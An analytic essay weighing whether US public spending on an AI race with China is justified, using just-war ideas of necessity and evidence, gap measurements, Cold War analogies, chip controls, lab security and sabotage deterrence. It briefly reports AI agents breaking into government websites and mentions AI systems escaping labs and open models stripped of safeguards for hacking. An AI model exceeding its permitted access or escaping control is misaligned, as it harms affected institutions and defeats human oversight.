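Walzer's objection to the Iraq planners' optimism also applies to assuming the worst about a rival when others bear the consequences. In the summer of 1940, Britain could point to a German army that had just conquered most of western Europe. The American government's evidence is that China builds good AI models, and it has to explain how these could lead to a comparable danger, and how soon.

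### How a lead could become dominance

The usual explanation starts with AI systems that do AI research. If those systems can design better ones, which then design still better ones, progress could speed up abruptly in a so-called intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but take this possibility seriously. They cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think continued scaling would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

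The leading state would then have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could locate the submarines and mobile launchers that would survive an attack today because the attacker could not find them. It might also design a missile defence that could stop any missiles left after an attack, or break into the networks that carry launch orders. A state with these abilities might never need to attack, because rival leaders who knew they could not retaliate would have to obey threats that they can now ignore.

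The other route to disaster is a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes change sides or refuse to shoot. AI systems that did these jobs might never refuse, and they could watch everyone at once. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues call this a reasonable fear. Permanent rule of this kind would be worse than most military defeats, since conquered peoples have usually outlasted their conquerors. If Walzer is right that the test is whether a community can carry on its way of life, a permanent foreign dictatorship is clearly grave enough.

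But Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home. The fear of permanent tyranny is therefore a reason to stop anyone from having such a system unchecked. It supports an American race only if American institutions would do better than Chinese ones at restraining the people in charge of the winning system. Many people will find that plausible, but it is a further assumption.

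The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that an attacker would have to destroy or intercept practically every warhead, since each one that survived could destroy a city. The attacker could also never rehearse under real conditions. The defender could make the task harder by building decoys, moving its launchers at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and finding other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

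He worries more that AI will help small groups build biological and chemical weapons, or turn a society against itself. Those dangers do not depend on which country leads in AI.

Sceptics have two further reasons for doubt, which Rendall and colleagues report. Spies might copy the leader's systems before it could exploit them. And even a brilliant design has to pass through procurement, production and training before an army can use it. The history of the atomic bomb supports both points. The United States had a complete monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which ended sooner than it expected, partly because of Soviet spies. During those four years it could not stop the Soviet Union from imposing communist governments on eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. (Its arsenal was small, however, and a superintelligence might not have that limitation.)

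Fearon's argument is strong when applied to any AI whose abilities people can describe, but weaker when applied to superintelligence, which by definition would think of things that people have not. Rendall and colleagues reply to him that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and they compare people who speculate about superintelligent weapons to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the argument from rivalry. If nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, there is no basis for claiming that it would give its owner a usable first strike, or that it would obey its owner. A decisive advantage is possible and would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, but the evidence for it is almost entirely reasoning about systems that do not exist.

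### Conquest and loss of primacy

Much of what officials fear from China falls short of conquest, such as the loss of primacy, or no longer being the strongest country. Most great powers have lost primacy without being destroyed. Britain had the world's largest navy for more than a century, accepted parity with the United States in a 1922 treaty, and remained a free country. It faced a much graver threat in 1940, when defeat would have brought occupation by a government that was about to murder millions.

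One obvious objection is that Britain gave way to a friendly democracy. China is neither friendly nor democratic, and losing primacy to it could do great harm. Taiwan, a democracy that Beijing claims as its territory, could lose its freedom altogether. That would be conquest, and it might well meet the gravity condition for the Taiwanese. But China does not need superintelligence to invade Taiwan, and the obvious defences against an invasion are missiles, mines and allies, which a state can acquire without entering a race to AGI.

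Domination from a distance is less severe than conquest but worse than loss of primacy. During the Cold War, Finland kept its parliament and market economy but avoided offending the Soviet Union, which shaped its foreign policy and some of its domestic politics. A China with a decisive advantage might put the United States in a similar position. Such a severe loss of independence might meet Walzer's broadest threshold but not Primoratz's.

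The official evidence is mostly about commercial dependence. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The chairmen warn that American companies now use Chinese models in the same way, and that prices and licence terms may become harsher once customers rely on them. In *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) describes how wide use of free Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use, and argues that the strategy reinforces China's industrial dominance. These are good reasons to worry about market share and security, but nobody would have called them a supreme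 emergency if the product were not AI.

The committees also describe a more violent threat. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download such models and cheaply remove their safeguards. Fearon expects this kind of danger, in which powerful tools spread to people no government controls. A larger American lead would not take those tools away, though better defences would help.

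### How far behind China is

How imminent the danger is depends partly on how far China trails the United States in AI. Several groups have measured this gap in different ways. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score and uses it to estimate how long ago an American model first matched the best current Chinese model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same method to hacking and related skills. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers so that anyone can run the models, while closed models stay on their developers' computers. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, compares the two kinds by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Tom's Hardware describes this work in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

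Other measures give scores instead of months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on one set of tests, LiveBench. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives scores from a broader index by the company Artificial Analysis. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares each country's computing power for AI.

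| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | China 7 months behind on average; range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | Open-weight 4 months behind on average |
| Barry, cyber index | Best open-weight model, which is Chinese, and closed models | 6 to 7 months behind |
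| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task that open-weight and closed models complete | Open-weight 4.4 months behind |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Mint | LiveBench scores of DeepSeek and Anthropic | 81.1 against 83.4 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Index scores of the best Chinese and American models | 47 against 65 |
| 80,000 Hours | Computing power for AI | United States has roughly 16 times as much |

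One score puts the best Chinese model about 3 per cent behind, and the other about 28 per cent. Percentage gaps on different tests aren't directly comparable, because scores bunch together when the best models answer most of the questions correctly and spread out again when the questions get harder. Artificial Analysis changed its tests this autumn, which accounts for some of the difference. Estimates of the gap in months are easier to interpret, and they range from about four to seven. The three comparisons of open-weight with closed models are not strictly comparisons between countries, but they are informative because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

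It is less clear which way the gap is moving. Many observers thought during 2026 that it was closing. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) cites Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, among others, for the view that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year. It also quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Mozilla's figures also support the view that the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the open models would catch up in about eleven months.

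Those rates may not hold. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, has data only up to 1 September. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world when it appeared in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. Chinese developers have since lost some of their access to foreign chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could widen to nine months, but it applies Epoch AI's figure for cyber skills to AI in general.

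The House committees write that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai. In September, an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from five months earlier. But a five-month lag is nearly the same as a six-month one. The example shows that China's models become dangerous as they improve, which is important, but it doesn't show that China is taking the lead.

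The committees also conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. In September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. If the committees are right, the threat of a Chinese lead is smaller than it appears from the test scores, because distillation requires a better model to copy. Stealing an entire model could close the gap immediately but would not put China ahead.

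China is much further behind in hardware. In November 2026, the Commission reported that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still lag behind Nvidia, that the gap in available computing power remains significant, and that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power for AI from machines it uses remotely in other countries and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to estimates in the Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. So over two-fifths of the supply depends on access that other governments might cut off.

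Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, thinks energy will decide the contest, because China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025 and can run larger numbers of less efficient chips. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that electricity cannot make up for China's lack of advanced chips and memory. Qian seems to be right about the next few years, though Heffernan's point could matter more if China learns to make good chips in large numbers.

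The commercial gap is also wide. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Qian notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

All these figures compare public models or estimate visible resources, so a secret Chinese project could in principle be further along. But it would need an enormous number of chips, and China is short of them. American laboratories also have unreleased models.

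### How close is the danger?

A seven-month lead today matters a great deal if superintelligence is two years away, but predicts very little about who will reach it first if it is twenty years away. The United States currently holds the lead. Experts disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, the combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade.

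Aschenbrenner claimed that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. China is about half a year behind, so it would have to gain roughly eighteen months to lead by even one year. Epoch AI's data show no Chinese model at the frontier at any time since 2023.

An intelligence explosion would make a short lead more valuable. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a seven-month lead would be worth nearly six years of ordinary progress. That might be a large military advantage, but six years of ordinary progress has never been enough for one great power to make another's nuclear arsenal useless. However, the explosion could be faster, and a leader whose AI improves itself might increase its lead each month.

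The best argument that the danger is close is that responding to it would take a long time. A danger is imminent when waiting any longer would remove the chance to stop it, which can be long before the harm occurs. Data centres and power stations take years to build, so if the United States waited until China was clearly ahead, and progress then sped up, it might have no time to catch up. This is a good reason to keep a lead and prepare early, but a weaker one for taking large risks now, because a country with half a year's lead and sixteen times the computing power can watch its rival for a while and still have time to respond.

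Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States feel safe enough to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but the implicit one was the larger, the better. She describes how people add worries about China's electricity, data and talent to the measured gap, and so stay afraid whatever the measurements show. For example, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, but many people believe talent is flowing back to China because a few famous researchers returned. If no lead would ever be large enough, officials could plead necessity indefinitely, so those who plead it ought to say what evidence would satisfy them.

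### Whether Beijing is racing

The argument also assumes that China is racing, as the United States fears, to build superintelligence and gain lasting dominance. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh denies this in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026), concluding that the story of such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In "When the Chips Are Down" (2026), he and three co-authors examine technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race.

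Rendall and colleagues draw on both works and say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also say that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the American technology industry. Companies that would receive the money have a reason to exaggerate the threat, and they know more about AI than the officials they are trying to persuade. The companies could still be right, so this is a reason to check their claim independently rather than reject it.

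Independent specialists mostly describe a different Chinese strategy. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" and that they want to use AI as a practical tool. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers appear to be competing along other lines, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because Beijing's policy favours this. Luong's account of free models and industrial growth is consistent with this, and it comes from the staff of the commission that called for a Manhattan Project.

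Chinese laboratories are still giving away most of their best models. The Chinese government would probably have stopped them if it expected those models to bring it a decisive advantage, so their openness is some evidence that it does not. In 1942, by contrast, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that the United States was building a bomb.

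There is evidence on the other side too. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told a conference in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the industry's ultimate goal, and DeepSeek's founder has long said that his company is trying to build AGI. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's best model in early 2027, the head of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long", the Hindustan Times reports. The House committees say that state investment funds and subsidised computing sustain several of these companies, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions would weaken the argument from openness.

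The two sets of evidence partly concern different actors. Some Chinese companies are plainly trying to build the most capable AI they can, while the Chinese state seems more interested in factories, exports and domestic control. This is only partly reassuring, because companies are also doing most of the racing in the United States, and Beijing could take over a successful private project faster than Washington could. Still, a supreme emergency requires more than an ambitious company in a rival country. On the public evidence, China could decide to race, and American behaviour may influence that decision.

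### Acting on a fear that may be mistaken

Nobody can be certain about China's intentions or about superintelligence, so it would be unreasonable to demand proof. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished between acts that are right given all the facts, right given what the agent believes, and right given the agent's evidence. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient dies of an allergy that no test could have revealed. Prescribing it was wrong given the facts but right given her evidence. If another doctor prescribes poison because he dreamed that it would work, his act is right only given what he believes.

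An act has an evidence-relative justification when it is right in the way the first doctor's was. Some just war theorists, including Jeff McMahan, would say she is merely excused, because they think only the facts can justify harming an innocent person. The disagreement matters for blame and compensation afterwards. But Congress cannot base its vote on facts that nobody knows, so it needs the evidence-relative standard. That standard is still demanding, and sincere fear is not enough to meet it.

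The strength of evidence needed depends on how much harm acting would do if the fear is false, so weak evidence can support safe precautions but not dangerous ones. In the comparison of *p* × *H* with *q* × *K*, *p* is the chance that China would otherwise gain a decisive advantage, multiplied by the share of that chance which the spending removes. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 5 per cent and the spending removes one-fifth of it, so that *p* is 1 per cent. If loss of control would be at least as bad as Chinese domination, the spending is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than one percentage point. If better evidence cut the chance of a decisive Chinese advantage to 1 per cent, that limit would fall to a fifth of a point.

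The comparison with insurance is limited for the same reason. A homeowner can insure against an unlikely fire without persuading anyone that it will happen, because the premium hurts nobody else. If buying the policy made the neighbours' houses more likely to burn down, they could reasonably ask for evidence of the risk it was meant to cover.

Walzer described the right kind of evidence in another chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars*, on when a state may strike before it is attacked. He required an evident intention to do harm, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a great increase in risk if the state waits. He did not think a rival's growing power was enough. Spending money is far milder than striking first, so a state may do it on weaker evidence, but these are still the right things to look for. China is doing a good deal to prepare, in the general sense that it is building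 chips, models and weapons. There is little evidence that it intends to use superintelligence to subdue the United States, and waiting does not yet add much risk.

### The German atomic bomb

The refugee physicists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1939 had much better evidence than people who fear a Chinese lead in AI have today. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Hitler's intentions were clear. The physicists were wrong about how far the Germans would get, but the evidence they had justified starting work on a bomb.

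The evidence then changed, but the programme was slower to adjust. In 1942 the German army gave up on producing a bomb in time for the war, and the remaining research stayed small. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof and sent a mission called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. They showed that the Germans had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had managed in Chicago two years earlier.

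Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project only because of the German threat. When he learned near the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb effort, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. He also recalled Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

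Groves reasonably kept checking in early 1944, since intelligence agencies do miss things and a mistaken all-clear could have been disastrous. But after Strasbourg, anyone who wanted the project to continue needed a new argument. Few of the scientists could demand one, because secrecy kept most of them from seeing the intelligence. The American AI programme has a similar weakness if only people with classified briefings can judge whether China is still a threat.

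### The missile gap

The fear of a Soviet lead in missiles rested on much weaker evidence. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October, many Americans believed it would soon have far more of these missiles than the United States. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1958 that the Soviets could have 100 by about 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this missile gap in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because secret reconnaissance flights had found no sign of a large deployment, but he could not reveal that evidence.

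In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much more of Soviet territory, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was four. The United States by then had several dozen intercontinental missiles, as well as missiles on submarines, so it was ahead. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that February that he saw no Soviet lead. The administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

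The estimates were wrong largely because they described what Soviet factories could produce rather than what they were producing. Air Force analysts usually gave the highest figures, and the Air Force was going to receive many of the new American missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about weapons he did not have. All three problems can affect judgements about Chinese AI. Analysts often reason from what China could do, companies that want government support help to describe the threat, and Chinese executives have their own reasons to boast.

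Two false alarms do not show that such fears are usually false. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the following month. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 also surprised many American experts. The missile gap shows that a government can learn a great deal by gathering evidence, since new reconnaissance did more to settle that question than four years of argument.

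The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose figures many researchers use, estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025. That is about a twelfth of what Trump claims China spends, which is more than $4 trillion with subsidies. SIPRI's estimate already includes items that Beijing leaves out of its official defence budget.

There is a serious argument that figures like SIPRI's are too low, because soldiers and shipyards cost less in China and because some military spending is hidden. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, tried to correct for both and estimated $711 billion for 2022, less than a fifth of Trump's $4 trillion. Spending $4 trillion would take about a fifth of China's economic output and exceed the $2.7 trillion that SIPRI estimates the whole world spent on its armed forces in 2024. Trump did not explain which subsidies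 he was counting, and unless someone can, his figure should not influence the vote on his request.

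## Whether the money would avert the danger, and whether safer means exist

Even if the fears about China are well founded, spending on the AI race would be unjustified if it did little to reduce the danger, or if a safer measure would do nearly as much. American officials have said far more about the threat than about either of these questions, although a plea of necessity depends on both.

### What necessity requires

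In its simplest version, the necessity rule allows a defender to do only as much harm as he must. If he can stop an attacker either by killing her or by breaking her leg, he has to break her leg. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, shows that this version works only when both methods are equally reliable. Suppose shooting the attacker dead has a 0.9 chance of saving the defender's life, while disarming her, which would break one of her ribs, has a 0.5 chance. If he always had to use the gentlest method with some hope of success, he would have to disarm her even if the chance were only 0.1. But if he could always use the most reliable method, he could kill her just to raise his chance of survival from 0.85 to 0.9.

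Lazar proposes comparing the options in pairs. A more harmful option is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful one, it gives enough extra protection to justify the extra harm it risks. The comparison includes harm to everyone, but harm to an uninvolved bystander counts for more than harm to the attacker. Lazar also uses the evidence-relative standard, so a defender is not at fault for overlooking a safer method he could not have known about.

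Lazar illustrates the comparison by giving each option two numbers, the harm it inflicts and the harm it averts. One option inflicts 10 units and averts 10, while another inflicts 15 and averts 14. The second protects the victims better, but it is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units to avert only four more. The same method works for AI policy, as in this table, whose figures are invented.

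| Policy | Expected harm it risks | Expected harm it averts |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Chip controls and better security | 2 | 30 |
| Chip controls, better security and a race | 15 | 36 |

Here the policy that includes a race gives the most protection and is proportionate, since it averts more harm than it risks. It still fails the test of necessity, because adding the race averts 6 more units of harm and risks 13 more. The race "might help", but to be necessary it would have to avert more than twice as much additional harm. If the safer measures averted only 10 units, however, the race would avert 26 more units for the same 13 units of added risk, and it would pass. To win this argument, supporters therefore have to show that the safer measures are weak.

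Lazar's examples involve individuals, and philosophers disagree about whether the same standard applies to states. In *War as Self-Defense* (2004), Jeff McMahan asks readers to imagine one person defending himself, then two people facing a shared threat, and so on until the violence amounts to a war. He thinks the same principles apply at every stage. Lazar replies that soldiers know much less than someone facing an attacker does about whether the threat is real and whether killing will stop it. Holding them to the individual standard would forbid almost every war, so he prefers a more permissive one.

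Lazar's reason for the permissive standard is that the strict one would leave nations unable to defend themselves by force. That reason does not apply to a peacetime government deciding how to spend its money, so it does not help supporters of race spending who might ask for the permissive standard too.

The related requirement of last resort is often taken to mean that a state must try everything else first. Walzer points out that no war could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, because a state could always send another diplomatic note. Under a more sensible version, which follows from Lazar's test, a state may skip an alternative if the evidence shows that it would give too little protection, but not merely because it is uncertain or unwelcome. The order can also matter, because two countries can more easily agree not to build something before either has built it. A government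 that races first may lose the chance to make the agreement it meant to seek later.

### What public money would add

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4 per cent of American GDP. That share of today's economy would be around $125 billion. The paper says that several AI Manhattan Projects are already under way with corporate money. American technology companies already spend several times $125 billion each year, though not all of it on frontier models, so the AI Arsenal would be a small addition to existing spending.

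Government purchases of advanced chips might not add fully to the country's supply. As long as chip factories sell every advanced chip they can make, a government order mostly diverts chips from other American buyers. More money would eventually lead to more factories and power stations, but private demand is already doing that.

Public money could matter more if private investment collapsed. Investors have put enormous sums into companies that may not earn them back, and a crash could leave American laboratories short of funds while Chinese ones kept their state support. This worry is reasonable, but it justifies planning to step in after a crash rather than spending now. A government could also merge the leading laboratories into one project, as Aschenbrenner expected it eventually would. Pooling their chips and researchers might speed up progress, or the loss of competition might slow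 it. A merger would depend more on legal powers than on the size of the AI Arsenal.

China could also copy what the money produced. A trained model is a file, so a thief could take it without taking any chips. A 2024 RAND report listed 38 ways to steal such a file and concluded that laboratories could not yet withstand a determined effort by the most capable states. If that is still true, spending to get ahead might help China obtain the same system sooner.

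Distillation has a similar effect without a break-in, because each improvement in American models gives Chinese developers better outputs to train on. If the House committees are right that much of China's progress comes this way, American advances will also advance Chinese models, and the gap might stay about the same however much the United States spends.

But anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and a country with far more chips can run more copies and use them for further research. An American advantage in hardware would therefore survive a theft that wiped out the advantage in software. This supports building data centres, but it also supports keeping chips away from China, which costs much less.

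Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead can help, because a better model can find flaws in software before an attacker's model does. But hospitals and power companies then have to repair the flaws, and many are slow to install even the repairs they already have. Paying them to install repairs would probably protect more people than a further advance at the frontier.

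On this evidence, spending at the level currently requested would do little to change who leads the race. A far larger programme might do more, but it would also increase the dangers of racing.

### Chip controls

Export controls limit China's access to advanced AI chips, its most serious shortage. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and nearly all of them depend on American designs or equipment. Unlike spending on the AI race, the controls reduce the chance of a Chinese lead without making anyone's AI more capable.

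American policy has not been consistent. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. Opponents said China was short of this kind of chip. Neither prediction has quite come true. Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip China is allowed to buy, but there has been "a paucity of orders" because the Chinese want to build their own. He thinks they are "probably many years behind".

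Licensed sales of H200 chips to China are hard to reconcile with the claim that national survival depends on the AI race. A government that believed this would surely stop licensing the sales before it took risks with everyone else's safety. Officials can reply that the H200 is old enough to be harmless, but the interest in keeping China dependent on it suggests that it is still useful.

A larger gap was that Chinese companies had been renting many of their advanced chips in other countries. The administration closed part of it in November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to prevent such rentals. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, according to BIS (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect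 on 19 November.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide companies based in China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading its work across linked data centres.

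The rule also requires operators of chips already abroad to get authorisation if they start renting them to a restricted customer, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences too, because the Commerce Department thinks chips sent there are especially likely to reach unauthorised users.

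John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, praised the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". Four days earlier, he and two other chairmen had asked Congress to put four bills on chip exports into the annual defence act, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, may be necessary because a court could strike down the rule, and Congress would then have to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to say that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and that it had backed the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The law firm also sees signs of a split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

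The best argument against tighter controls is that they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will lose its leverage and its sales. But weak Chinese demand for the H200 suggests that Beijing wants its own industry whatever Washington allows. Controls probably make that effort somewhat more urgent while depriving China of the foreign chips it needs now.

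Controls can also provoke the country they target. In July 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, which strengthened those in Tokyo who wanted war. China's position is much less desperate, since its economy and armed forces can function without the best AI chips. Still, the controls were a source of friction when Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An offer to relax them could be useful in a negotiation, if the United States has not already lifted them without getting anything in return.

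### Security at the laboratories

Stopping theft would protect whatever lead the United States has. It would also help under almost any policy, since a country has reason to keep its models from being stolen whether it wants to race, slow down or sign an agreement. Supporters of race spending should want this done first, because China could steal a more powerful system if the laboratory built it before being able to protect it.

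Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise that security must address insiders as well as hackers, and that it must be balanced against productivity. Strict background checks could drive away foreign-born researchers, on whom American laboratories depend heavily. Isolating the most sensitive computers from the internet would slow experiments. These drawbacks are real, but they are mostly added expense and slower work, and they fall on the companies and the country whose safety is at stake.

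The same precautions can also help stop AI systems from escaping, since limits on what can leave a laboratory's network would make both theft and escape harder. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites this year.

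Better security would do less against distillation, because a copier can collect a model's answers through the product that companies sell and train its own model on them. Companies can check who their customers are, limit how many questions each may ask and watch for suspicious patterns, but a determined copier can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Keeping the best models off the market would work better but would cost the companies a great deal of revenue. So security could preserve much, but not all, of the American lead.

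### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang now leads AI work at Meta. They argue that neither superpower would let the other build an AI system that gave it total dominance. Rivals could sabotage such a project with cyberattacks or, as a last step, bomb its data centres. The three call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

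They argue that a rival that loses control of its AI endangers other countries as much as one that keeps control and uses it to dominate them, so other states have a motive to intervene in both cases. The threat should also be easy to maintain, because attacking a large data centre is much easier than building one. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states say in advance how they would escalate, let others see into their data centres and build them far from cities.

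Sabotage does not always lead to war. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran did not go to war over it, but it replaced the machines and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Sabotage might delay an AI project in a similar way, but the saboteur would have to keep repeating it as the rival learned to defend itself.

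Critics, including Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, doubt that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on intelligence about what a rival's software may soon be able to do. The rival might have hidden a second data centre, or might be building only a better chatbot. With such uncertain intelligence, a state could wait too long or attack a harmless project.

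Katzke and Futerman expect some of the same attacks but think they could lead to war. A state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might wrongly convince itself that a limited strike would stay limited. As a deliberate policy, then, MAIM is far riskier than chip controls or better security. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, would say they are describing an existing situation and trying to make it less dangerous. That is a fair defence of their advice about communication and transparency.

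Whoever is right, MAIM gives little support to a race. If threats of sabotage work, the United States and China can each use them to stop the other's bid for dominance. If they don't work, the United States has lost one alternative to racing, but racing would still have to be better than the remaining ones. A supporter of racing could argue that only the United States is strong enough to make such threats credible, but then it could deter China without racing.

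### A coordinated slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Two years earlier he had called for democracies to seek military superiority through AI. Now he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

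The proposal has practical advantages. Most of the leading developers are American, so a few companies and one government could slow frontier development considerably without China's consent. A slowdown would also cost the United States less of its lead because Chinese developers who rely on distilling American models would have less to copy. And the United States could speed up again if China began to catch up.

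Chinese developers who do not rely on copying would use an American pause to close the gap, which is only about half a year. An agreement among American companies to slow down might break antitrust law, and a company that refused to join would gain customers from those that did. A pause could also be hard to end if laboratories lost staff or investors, or hard to maintain if every new Chinese model caused panic. These objections are strongest against a long unilateral halt. A modest slowdown with a clear condition for resuming would risk much less.

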